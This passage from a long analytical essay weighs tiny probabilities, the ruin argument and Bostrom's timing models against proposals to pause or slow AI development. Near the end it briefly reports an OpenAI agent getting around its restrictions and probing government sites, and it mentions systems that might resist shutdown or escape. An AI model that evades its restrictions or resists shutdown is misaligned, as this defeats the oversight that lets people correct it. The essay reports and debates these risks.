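Few people would buy the pint for this reason, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. Yudkowsky offered no satisfactory answer in his original post and left the problem to other philosophers.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

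In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use another example to show that giving up expected value doesn't remove the problem. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket gives you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 10⁻²¹, and you die that night.

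Any theory of how to rank such gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness.** The theory recommends giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point the theory permits refusing a swap, however much better the new prize is and however slightly its probability falls.
- **Intransitivity.** On the theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

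The paradox also applies to losses, the form that matters for precaution. If a year of suffering is certain, multiplying its length by ten while cutting its probability by 0.1% seems to make the prospect worse, and so does each repetition of this change. If so, and if "worse than" is transitive, a chance of less than 10⁻²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering is worse than one certain year, and people should accept the year to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses than for gains, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

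Recklessness has serious problems of its own. Given a few weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. If our descendants are reckless, they may spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve something infinitely good, even if they are almost certain that nobody can. They may then never build the excellent but finite society they could have had. Similarly, someone who is reckless about AI risk may have less reason to focus on AI than on a far less likely danger with even higher stakes.

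### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism as the least bad option. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. His intuition favours the nets, but he argues that we shouldn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

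These results are a good reason not to ignore a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. They are weaker support for acting on a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, which people could be right to ignore even if ignoring a 1% chance is a mistake.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must rank gambles in strange ways. Suppose someone would never prefer a one in a billion chance of saving people, however many, to saving 1,000 for certain. They might still prefer such a chance to saving one person for certain, if it could save enough people. But if we multiply the number of people saved in both options by 1,000, they can no longer prefer the long shot, even though only the scale has changed. If instead they would never prefer the long shot even to saving one person, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where they rank saving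 an enormous number of people at the lower one as no better than saving very few at the higher one.

Another of his arguments is that rejecting fanaticism can make today's choices depend on ancient Egypt. Suppose value has an upper limit of 1, and a world in which N good lives are ever lived has a value of N ÷ (N + 1,000). You can add 10 good lives for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 2,000. The table shows how much expected value each option adds:

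| Good lives in ancient Egypt | 10 lives for certain | 1% chance of 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00014 |

The right choice is the certain lives if ancient Egypt was empty and the gamble if 10,000 people lived well there, even though nothing you do can affect those people. This seems absurd, but not obviously more absurd than buying the stranger a pint to save humanity.

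### The main ways out

One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value is bounded, as in the Egyptian example. The bound sets a minimum probability that can count. If the whole future is worth at most a million times what we give up to take a precaution, a chance of less than one in a million of losing that future can't justify the precaution.

Limiting how good an outcome can be makes choices depend on remote events and strangely indifferent to very large differences. If 10¹⁰ years of happy life were already close to the limit, 10⁸⁰ years would be hardly any better. The limit also doesn't cover a future full of suffering, unless badness is limited too.

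Finding a bounded theory the most convincing is also not enough to avoid recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone gives any credence to an unbounded theory, and combines theories by expected utility, the unbounded theory makes their overall ranking reckless. That person could avoid this by following only the theory they find most likely, but they would then ignore their own doubts.

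Another way out is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But an outcome's probability depends on how specifically we describe it. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1% and someone divides it into a million equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in 100 million. A person who ignored everything below one in a million would then ignore the whole risk. We can avoid this by grouping the worst outcomes together and ignoring them only if their combined probability is below the threshold.

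That version still treats probabilities on either side of the threshold very differently. With a threshold of one in a million, a 0.9 in a million chance of human extinction would matter less than a 1.1 in a million chance that one person breaks a leg. The threshold is also hard to justify, because nothing important seems to change at one in a million.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) suggests not using formal decision theory where it leads to bad results, since people managed without it for most of history. This is a reasonable response to the devil's offers. But the theory gives bad results when values are huge, and the argument from irreversibility usually relies on a huge loss. Someone who uses the theory to show that this loss is overwhelming can't then abandon it when the same reasoning implies that they should buy a pint.

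Policymakers have to choose between these positions only if the probability really is tiny. They have to check whether it is, because people often put more trust in a very small estimate than it deserves.

### Why a tiny estimate may not mean a tiny risk

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

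P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times the scientists' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

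Physicists made such a mistake before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, when they considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, partly because similar natural collisions had not destroyed the planets and stars we can see. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Observers can only live on planets that have survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

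The correction lowered the estimate, but the collider had been running on the basis of a flawed argument. The original analysis also needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

Later, a physicist working on the Large Hadron Collider said the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). We could safely ignore a risk that small, but the chance of an error in the reasoning behind the figure is vastly greater. The collider's safety case was stronger than this figure suggests, because it used several lines of argument. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

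The same formula can make almost any imagined danger look serious. Suppose someone claims that a new chess program will kill everyone. We think the claim is absurd, but we allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that our reasons are flawed. If we also assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in that case, the risk is one in a million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss is ten billion lives.

The mistake is in the second 1 in 1,000, the chance of extinction if our reasons for thinking the program safe are flawed. A flaw in those reasons doesn't make the program likely to kill anyone. If the chance of extinction given a flaw is 10⁻¹², a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw adds only 10⁻¹⁵ to the risk. The chance of extinction given a flaw therefore needs its own defence, such as a known way the disaster could happen.

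Ord and colleagues accept that the hardest part to estimate is P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. In their Large Hadron Collider example, they treat up to 1,000 expected deaths as acceptable and assume a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The collider is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They think anyone who puts it that low should offer a substantive argument, which is fair, but anyone who puts it higher should offer one too.

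They also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Balfour's mugger answers that two tiny risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference matters when the future of humanity is at stake. But Pascal can't use that difference to choose without evidence about which risk is larger. An AI system that can write and run its own code differs from the pencil because people can describe how it might cause harm.

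For AI, the formula mainly affects people who say the risk is negligible. An estimate of 10% stays at about 10% after the same allowance for error. Very high estimates should come down. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall estimate is (0.99 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or about 90%.

### The ruin argument

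Small risks also matter because people may take them many times. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare humanity to a gambler who can't return to the table after losing everything. A small risk of ruin may look reasonable each time, but the chance of avoiding ruin shrinks with every bet. If humanity takes an independent 0.1% risk of extinction 1,000 times, its chance of survival is only 37%, as with the earlier risk of 1 in 1,000 per century. After 10,000 times, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

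Small risks add up when they are repeated, which is a strong objection to judging each one separately. Suppose a regulator approves any AI system with less than a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and companies release 20 systems a year that only just pass. The chance of extinction over ten years is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Few people would accept that rule, even if each approval seemed reasonable. Ignoring tiny probabilities has the same problem, so any threshold should apply to the total risk that a policy allows.

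Irreversibility also weakens one defence of maximising expected value, that gains and losses average out in the long run. Wilkinson uses a version of this defence for moral choices, where many people make many separate decisions. But extinction would leave nobody to make the later decisions that averaging out requires.

None of this determines whether a single risk is worth taking. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk once has a 99.9% chance of surviving it, and the 37% applies only if they or others keep taking similar risks. Even repeated risks don't necessarily make disaster certain. If the risk starts at 0.1% and people halve it each time, the total never exceeds 0.2%. Whether the risk from developing AI is closer to the constant one or the shrinking one depends on whether safety improves faster than the systems become dangerous.

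Taleb and colleagues have a separate argument that would apply to single choices. They say that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This form of fanaticism gives no reason to prefer a 1% risk of ruin to a 2% risk, because both expected losses are infinite. It also seems to forbid nearly everything, since hardly any action has zero chance of contributing to ruin.

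They avoid that result by limiting the principle to "genuine" risks of ruin that could spread through a whole system. On their account, genetically modified crops carry such a risk and nuclear power mostly doesn't. They treat some natural risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend partly on how likely ruin is, so the argument still needs probabilities.

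### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the loss in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) and related papers. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, but he objects to how people calculate the number of future lives an action would save.

He argues that one mistake is to confuse cumulative risk with risk per period. Bostrom's hundred million lives come from a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in the chance that humanity loses its whole future. If that future is a billion years long, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of doing so, it needs an average risk below about two in a million per century. Most actions reduce the risk only in the near future. A company that lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ lowers the risk over a billion years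 by far less, unless the later centuries are already extremely safe.

A related mistake is to leave out background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. A constantly high risk leaves less future to save, as in the earlier example of a 10% risk per century, although people who think the world is very dangerous often take the danger as a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe.

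The usual answer is that the danger will soon pass. How soon, and how completely? Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century, and people can cut it to 19%. The table shows how much longer humanity could then expect to last, counting only the centuries it survives:

| Risk in later centuries | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5 years |
| 20% for 50 more centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
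| 20% for 20 more centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 120 years |
| 20% for 10 more centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 years |
| 1 in 100 from next century | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 from next century | 10,000 years |

The same action is worth 2,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. Its value is astronomical only if the risk falls both soon and very far. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect this.

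Supporters of existential risk reduction have reasons, such as Bostrom's point about settlements in space, and some also expect well-aligned AI to deal with other dangers. They can add that nobody needs to be sure, because a 10% chance of the last row and a 90% chance of the first still give an expected gain of about 1,000 years. This is a good reply at 10%. If the chance were much smaller, supporters would have to assume an even longer future to keep the expected gain large, and they would again be multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

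They can also leave most of the future out of the calculation. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point prevents about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and Thorstad's criticisms don't affect that figure.

### If the risk from AI isn't tiny

Many people who worry about AI say that objections about tiny probabilities don't apply to them. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the comparison with Pascal's mugging isn't relevant because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Ord's estimate was 1 in 10. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks than that.

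A critic can answer that the risk may be large while the effect of any one action is tiny. A donation that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion will almost certainly not prevent one. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such actions to voting, which few people consider fanatical although one vote almost never decides an election. The comparison is fair if the effects add up. A thousand research projects that each cut the risk by one in 100,000 would together cut it by about one percentage point, whereas paying the mugger a thousand times wouldn't make him any more likely to have the powers he claims.

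So the charge of fanaticism fails if the risk is somewhere near these estimates and the proposed action would noticeably reduce it. But the case for acting then depends on the estimate, and the fact that extinction is permanent is not enough by itself. Suppose a safety law would remove a tenth of the risk, and count only people now alive:

| Chance of extinction without the law | Expected deaths the law prevents |
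|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million |
| 0.38% | 3 million |
| One in a million | 800 |

Extinction is equally irreversible in every row. If the law's costs were comparable to a million deaths, it would be worth passing in the first two rows but not in the third. Someone who would still support it at one in a million must also count future lives. If there are 10¹⁶ of those, the law would prevent an expected loss of a billion lives. But its supporter would then have to answer Thorstad and explain why they wouldn't buy the stranger a pint.

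## When delay can also be irreversible: judging proposals to slow AI

A law that slows AI to prevent deaths may also cause deaths if AI would have saved people during the delay, and those deaths would be permanent too. The last step in judging an argument from irreversibility is therefore to check whether caution would cause permanent losses large enough to change the conclusion.

### When every option has a worst case

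Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. In his most familiar example, a government that requires years of tests before it approves a drug protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients may die while they wait for a good one. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power avoids meltdowns but will probably burn more coal. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks.

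He suggests several psychological reasons for this. People mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A death caused by an AI system would be in the news, but if someone died of Alzheimer's disease five years before AI helped to cure it, nobody would report that as a death from delay. These biases are a reason to count the less visible deaths deliberately, but they don't show that caution about AI is wrong, since biased people can still be right.

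In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson made a related argument about what he called the catastrophe principle, under which we should impose a remedy, such as a ban, if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. This is close to conclusion (c), that possibility is enough. Manson compared the principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God exists. One standard objection is that a god might instead reward doubters and punish believers. That possibility supports disbelief just as strongly, so the wager doesn't help people decide whether to believe.

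The same thing happens with AI. If the possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a policy, then governments must ban advanced AI because it might kill everyone, and they must not ban it because a ban might leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped. Manson concluded that a possible catastrophe can't rationally compel us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy won't itself lead to catastrophe.

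A defender could restrict the principle to remedies that carry no risk of catastrophe. But it would then hardly ever apply, because anyone who takes a technology's remote dangers seriously must also take the remedy's remote dangers seriously. The defender could instead say that an AI takeover is more credible than a pandemic that only AI could stop, but that reintroduces probability, as Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat did.

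Few supporters of precaution would accept the catastrophe principle in this bare form, and Manson's argument doesn't count against the weak precautionary principle. The argument shows that we have to compare the dangers on the two sides, not that they are equal.

### What delay could lose for good

The most certain loss is the people who will die during the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Nobody knows how many of these deaths advanced AI could prevent, or how soon.

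Permanent stagnation is a less certain but larger loss, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. In his 2013 paper, he suggested that a stable global regime might use constant surveillance and behaviour-altering drugs to block technological change for good. His 2026 paper describes a more ordinary route, in which governments keep extending a short moratorium until it is permanent in practice. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to expect decades more life, and so prefer to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing.

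We can test this claim like any other claim of irreversibility, by asking who would want to end the ban and what would stop them. Many companies and governments would want to end it, so it would last only if they couldn't escape its enforcement. If there were a 2% chance each year that governments repealed the ban, it would last 50 years on average. For most people now alive, that is almost as bad as a permanent ban, but it hardly matters for a civilisation that might last a billion years.

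If a ban really did become permanent, it could easily outweigh the good it did. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a pause would cut this to 8% but might turn into permanent stagnation. If s is the chance that it does, the probability of an OK outcome with the pause is:

(1 − s) × 92%

This is higher than the original 90% only if s is below about 2.2%. At 3%, a follower of maxipok should reject the pause.

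Enforcement could also do permanent damage. Bostrom warns that monitoring everyone in the world, or censoring dangerous information indefinitely, would itself create serious existential risks without adequate safeguards. The Strong World Government case raised a similar problem. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone. But if hardware kept improving during a pause, people might eventually be able to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then have to search homes or give up.

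Bostrom also warned in 2013 that people could use "speculative risk-mongering" to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk. He suggested that people who become more worried about existential risk should try to worry less about smaller dangers, such as occasional terrorist attacks, to keep their total fear about the same. This might limit the growth of security agencies, but it wouldn't stop a government from using the fear of extinction to justify such measures.

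### How much safer would a year's delay have to make us?

How we judge a proposal to slow AI depends on whether we count future people. Bostrom counts them all in his 2003 astronomical waste argument. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support life. He conservatively estimates that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling our part of the universe.

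That sounds like an argument for rushing, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. A future of a billion years gives the same figure:

1% × 10⁹ years = 10⁷ years  
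1 percentage point ÷ 10⁷ years = 10⁻⁷ percentage points per year

A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. This assumes that every year of the future is equally valuable, that a delay only moves everything back, and that humanity will survive for the full billion years if it avoids this one catastrophe. Thorstad's objections apply to the last assumption.

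A year's delay is harder to justify if we count only people alive today. About 62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If AI would save all of them as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would let 0.75% of humanity die. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of humanity in expectation, so the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 points to make up for those deaths. That is 7.5 million times the reduction needed if we also count future people.

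This second calculation is optimistic about how many deaths AI could prevent. Even a cure for every disease wouldn't save everyone from accidents and violence, and hospitals would need time to adopt it. If AI could prevent only a third of deaths, the required reduction would be 0.25 points. The calculation also gives every death the same weight, regardless of the person's age.

The first calculation leaves out the existential risks that advanced AI might have removed, which humanity still faces during a delay. On Ord's 2020 estimates, the risks other than AI combine to about 9% per century, or roughly 0.09 percentage points a year. If safe superintelligence would remove all of them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.09 points to compensate. That is nearly a million times the reduction in the original argument, but still much smaller than 0.75.

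The table shows what share of the risk from AI a one-year delay would have to remove:

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Counting only people now alive | Counting future people and other existential risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | More than all of it | 24% |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 25% | 3% |
| 10% (Ord's estimate, treated as extinction) | 7.5% | 0.9% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median, cares only about people now alive, and believes that AI would save everyone should oppose a one-year delay even if it would eliminate the risk. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate should support the delay if it would remove a tenth of the risk, whether or not they care only about people now alive.

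D. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same trade-off to decide when to launch AGI. Humanity should wait as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than the other existential risks it faces that year. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today and each year falls by a tenth of its level the year before. If the other risks total 0.09 percentage points a year, humanity should wait about 30 years, until the risk from AI is just below 1%. If safety research reduced the risk by only a fiftieth each year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

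### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper covers only the interests of people now alive and leaves those of future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die of something within a few decades.

In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. They have 40 years left on average without it. If it works, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when:

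(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a huge extension of life, for which there is no evidence yet.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long people should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. These are some of his results, where the columns show how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

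| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is often pointless when safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it improves very quickly, so the longest waits mostly come in between. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about 30 years if we include future people, but only eight months if we leave them out.

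These short waits partly reflect an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. In reality only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most deaths come late in life. On his assumption, people facing a 20% risk should launch when it has fallen to about 18.6%. With 0.75% in the same formula, they should wait until it has fallen to about 6%, which takes about 11 years instead of eight months. That wait is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, his table clearly overstates the harm of a short delay.

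He also tests other assumptions. If people give less weight to later years, at a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as it is now, they should launch immediately. If they are moderately averse to risk as well, they should wait 1.1 years. If other medical advances made people live much longer anyway, the best delay would be longer, rising from 1.3 to 6.3 years in one scenario with a 50% risk.

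Bostrom favours moving quickly to a system with human-level abilities, then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after that system is built, because researchers can then study the real thing. In one version of his model, they remove about 30% of the risk in the first 0.3 years and a quarter of what is left over the following year. If the risk starts at 20%, people should pause for those 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of about 10%. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the chance of a takeover.

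Bostrom argues that if the risk is unknown, people need a policy that responds to safety tests more than they need a fixed launch date. The gains from such a policy are the option value of waiting. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years because good results let people launch sooner.

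### What critics say about the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is a little unfair to Bostrom, who says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But one commenter on the online version expects people to forget that qualification and quote the paper's surgery comparison as if it settled the matter.

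The same commenter objects that a surgeon asks the patient's permission, and that people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom replies that his paper does discuss concern for family, and that people love their parents as well as their children. He also says that anyone can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He thinks that counting only people now alive may be part of a more complicated moral view, and so is worth studying separately, but he doesn't claim that it is the correct view.

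Another commenter objects to the moral view itself, arguing that if earlier generations had cared only about themselves, they might have risked everything on very small chances of immortality, and we might not exist. This is a good reason not to base policy on that view alone, but Bostrom doesn't propose doing so.

A third participant defends the paper by arguing that most people seem to care far more about their living relatives than about the distant future. The participant cites falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most direct way. This is some evidence about what voters want, but it doesn't show that they are right to ignore future people.

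A patient who chooses surgery takes on only their own risk, but launching AI would expose everyone to it. The surgery comparison therefore leaves out a conflict between people's interests, even among those now alive. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay would be in their interest if it cut the risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 10 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that policymakers should launch sooner if they give extra weight to the worst off, who are often old or sick.

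### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), but started from economic growth. As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

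Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life is currently worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year gives people 10% more consumption, while the risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of their consumption, so they should run it. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

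How long this takes depends on their preferences:

| Relative risk aversion | How long to run AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% |

The technology and yearly risk are the same in both rows. The only difference is that extra consumption loses its value faster in the second. If AI also saves lives, the planner can accept a much larger total risk, because people are then trading one chance of death for another, and a longer life remains valuable when they are rich.

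Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds growth from other sources and progress in safety. Both seem to matter a good deal, because people have less reason to gamble on AI if they would get richer without it, and a reason to wait if a pause makes it safer. A more basic objection, which comes from the argument from irreversibility, is that Jones's planner can stop running AI after 4.5 years, while people who fear a takeover doubt that anyone could. The model therefore fits a technology that stays under control until an accident better than it fits a system that might resist being switched off.

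### A prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and many others signed it.

The irreversible outcome is mainly loss of control to a system that nobody could then stop. Like the strong precautionary principle, the statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but it is more limited because it covers one technology and specifies when the prohibition should end. Its supporters can also point out that researchers could keep using weaker AI systems in medicine. If those systems could prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, a year's prohibition would have to cut the risk by about 0.38 points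 instead of 0.75.

The prohibition is hard to assess because it has no fixed length. If the risk is 10% and we count only people now alive, a prohibition that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile for only about 13 years if each year of delay offset 0.75 percentage points of that benefit, or 27 years if it offset 0.38. The true limits are shorter because people's death rates rise with age. If we also count future people and include the other existential risks, the prohibition could last for about a century. If the risk is 95%, as someone who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might think, a prohibition that worked would be worthwhile for longer than anyone now alive could expect to live. The case for the prohibition therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which the statement doesn't estimate.

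The condition about scientific consensus addresses the right question, but it doesn't specify which experiments could answer it during the prohibition. Researchers could study weaker systems and work on theory. But if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest when researchers have the real system, a prohibition on building it would rule out the most useful experiments. Supporters could reply that those experiments are also the most dangerous, since a system strong enough to be worth studying might be strong enough to escape. Both points are reasonable, but together they make it hard to see how a broad consensus would ever form.

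The best argument for the prohibition is that governments could lift it later, while nobody could recall a superintelligence that had taken control. This difference would be smaller if the conditions for lifting the prohibition were impossible to meet, or if the agency enforcing it became powerful enough to stop governments from closing it.

Opponents have practical objections too. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause could backfire:

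- Development might move to secret programmes or to less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security might move it from companies to armies, with less public oversight.
- Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced very suddenly when it ended.
- If no catastrophe happened, people might stop listening to those who had warned of one.

He thinks an international agreement with good inspections could avoid some of these problems, such as secret military work. But such a pause would also be the most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. Governments could reduce that risk by having the treaty expire after, say, five years unless they voted to renew it, although some would worry that it would expire at the wrong moment.

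### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much less in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

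If we count only people now alive, a delay of one to two years would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, that means removing up to 15% of it, which seems achievable if companies use the time well, though nobody can show that it is. If the risk is 1%, a two-year delay could never be worthwhile on the same assumptions, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk. If we also count future people and the other existential risks, a delay of one to two years would need to cut the risk by only 0.09 to 0.18 points.

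Because it includes evaluators, this proposal offers a clearer way to learn than the prohibition does. For example, evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the July attack on Hugging Face before the victim disclosed it. The proposal would be stronger if companies agreed in advance which findings would make them extend the delay.

A pause should also be easy to undo, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence of this. In August the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new and most capable model.

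They may even have been too easy to end. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions. The company then paused most other work with its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), though it could still release that model later. The newer pause depends on a condition and has no fixed length, so it will be a better test of whether such pauses end.

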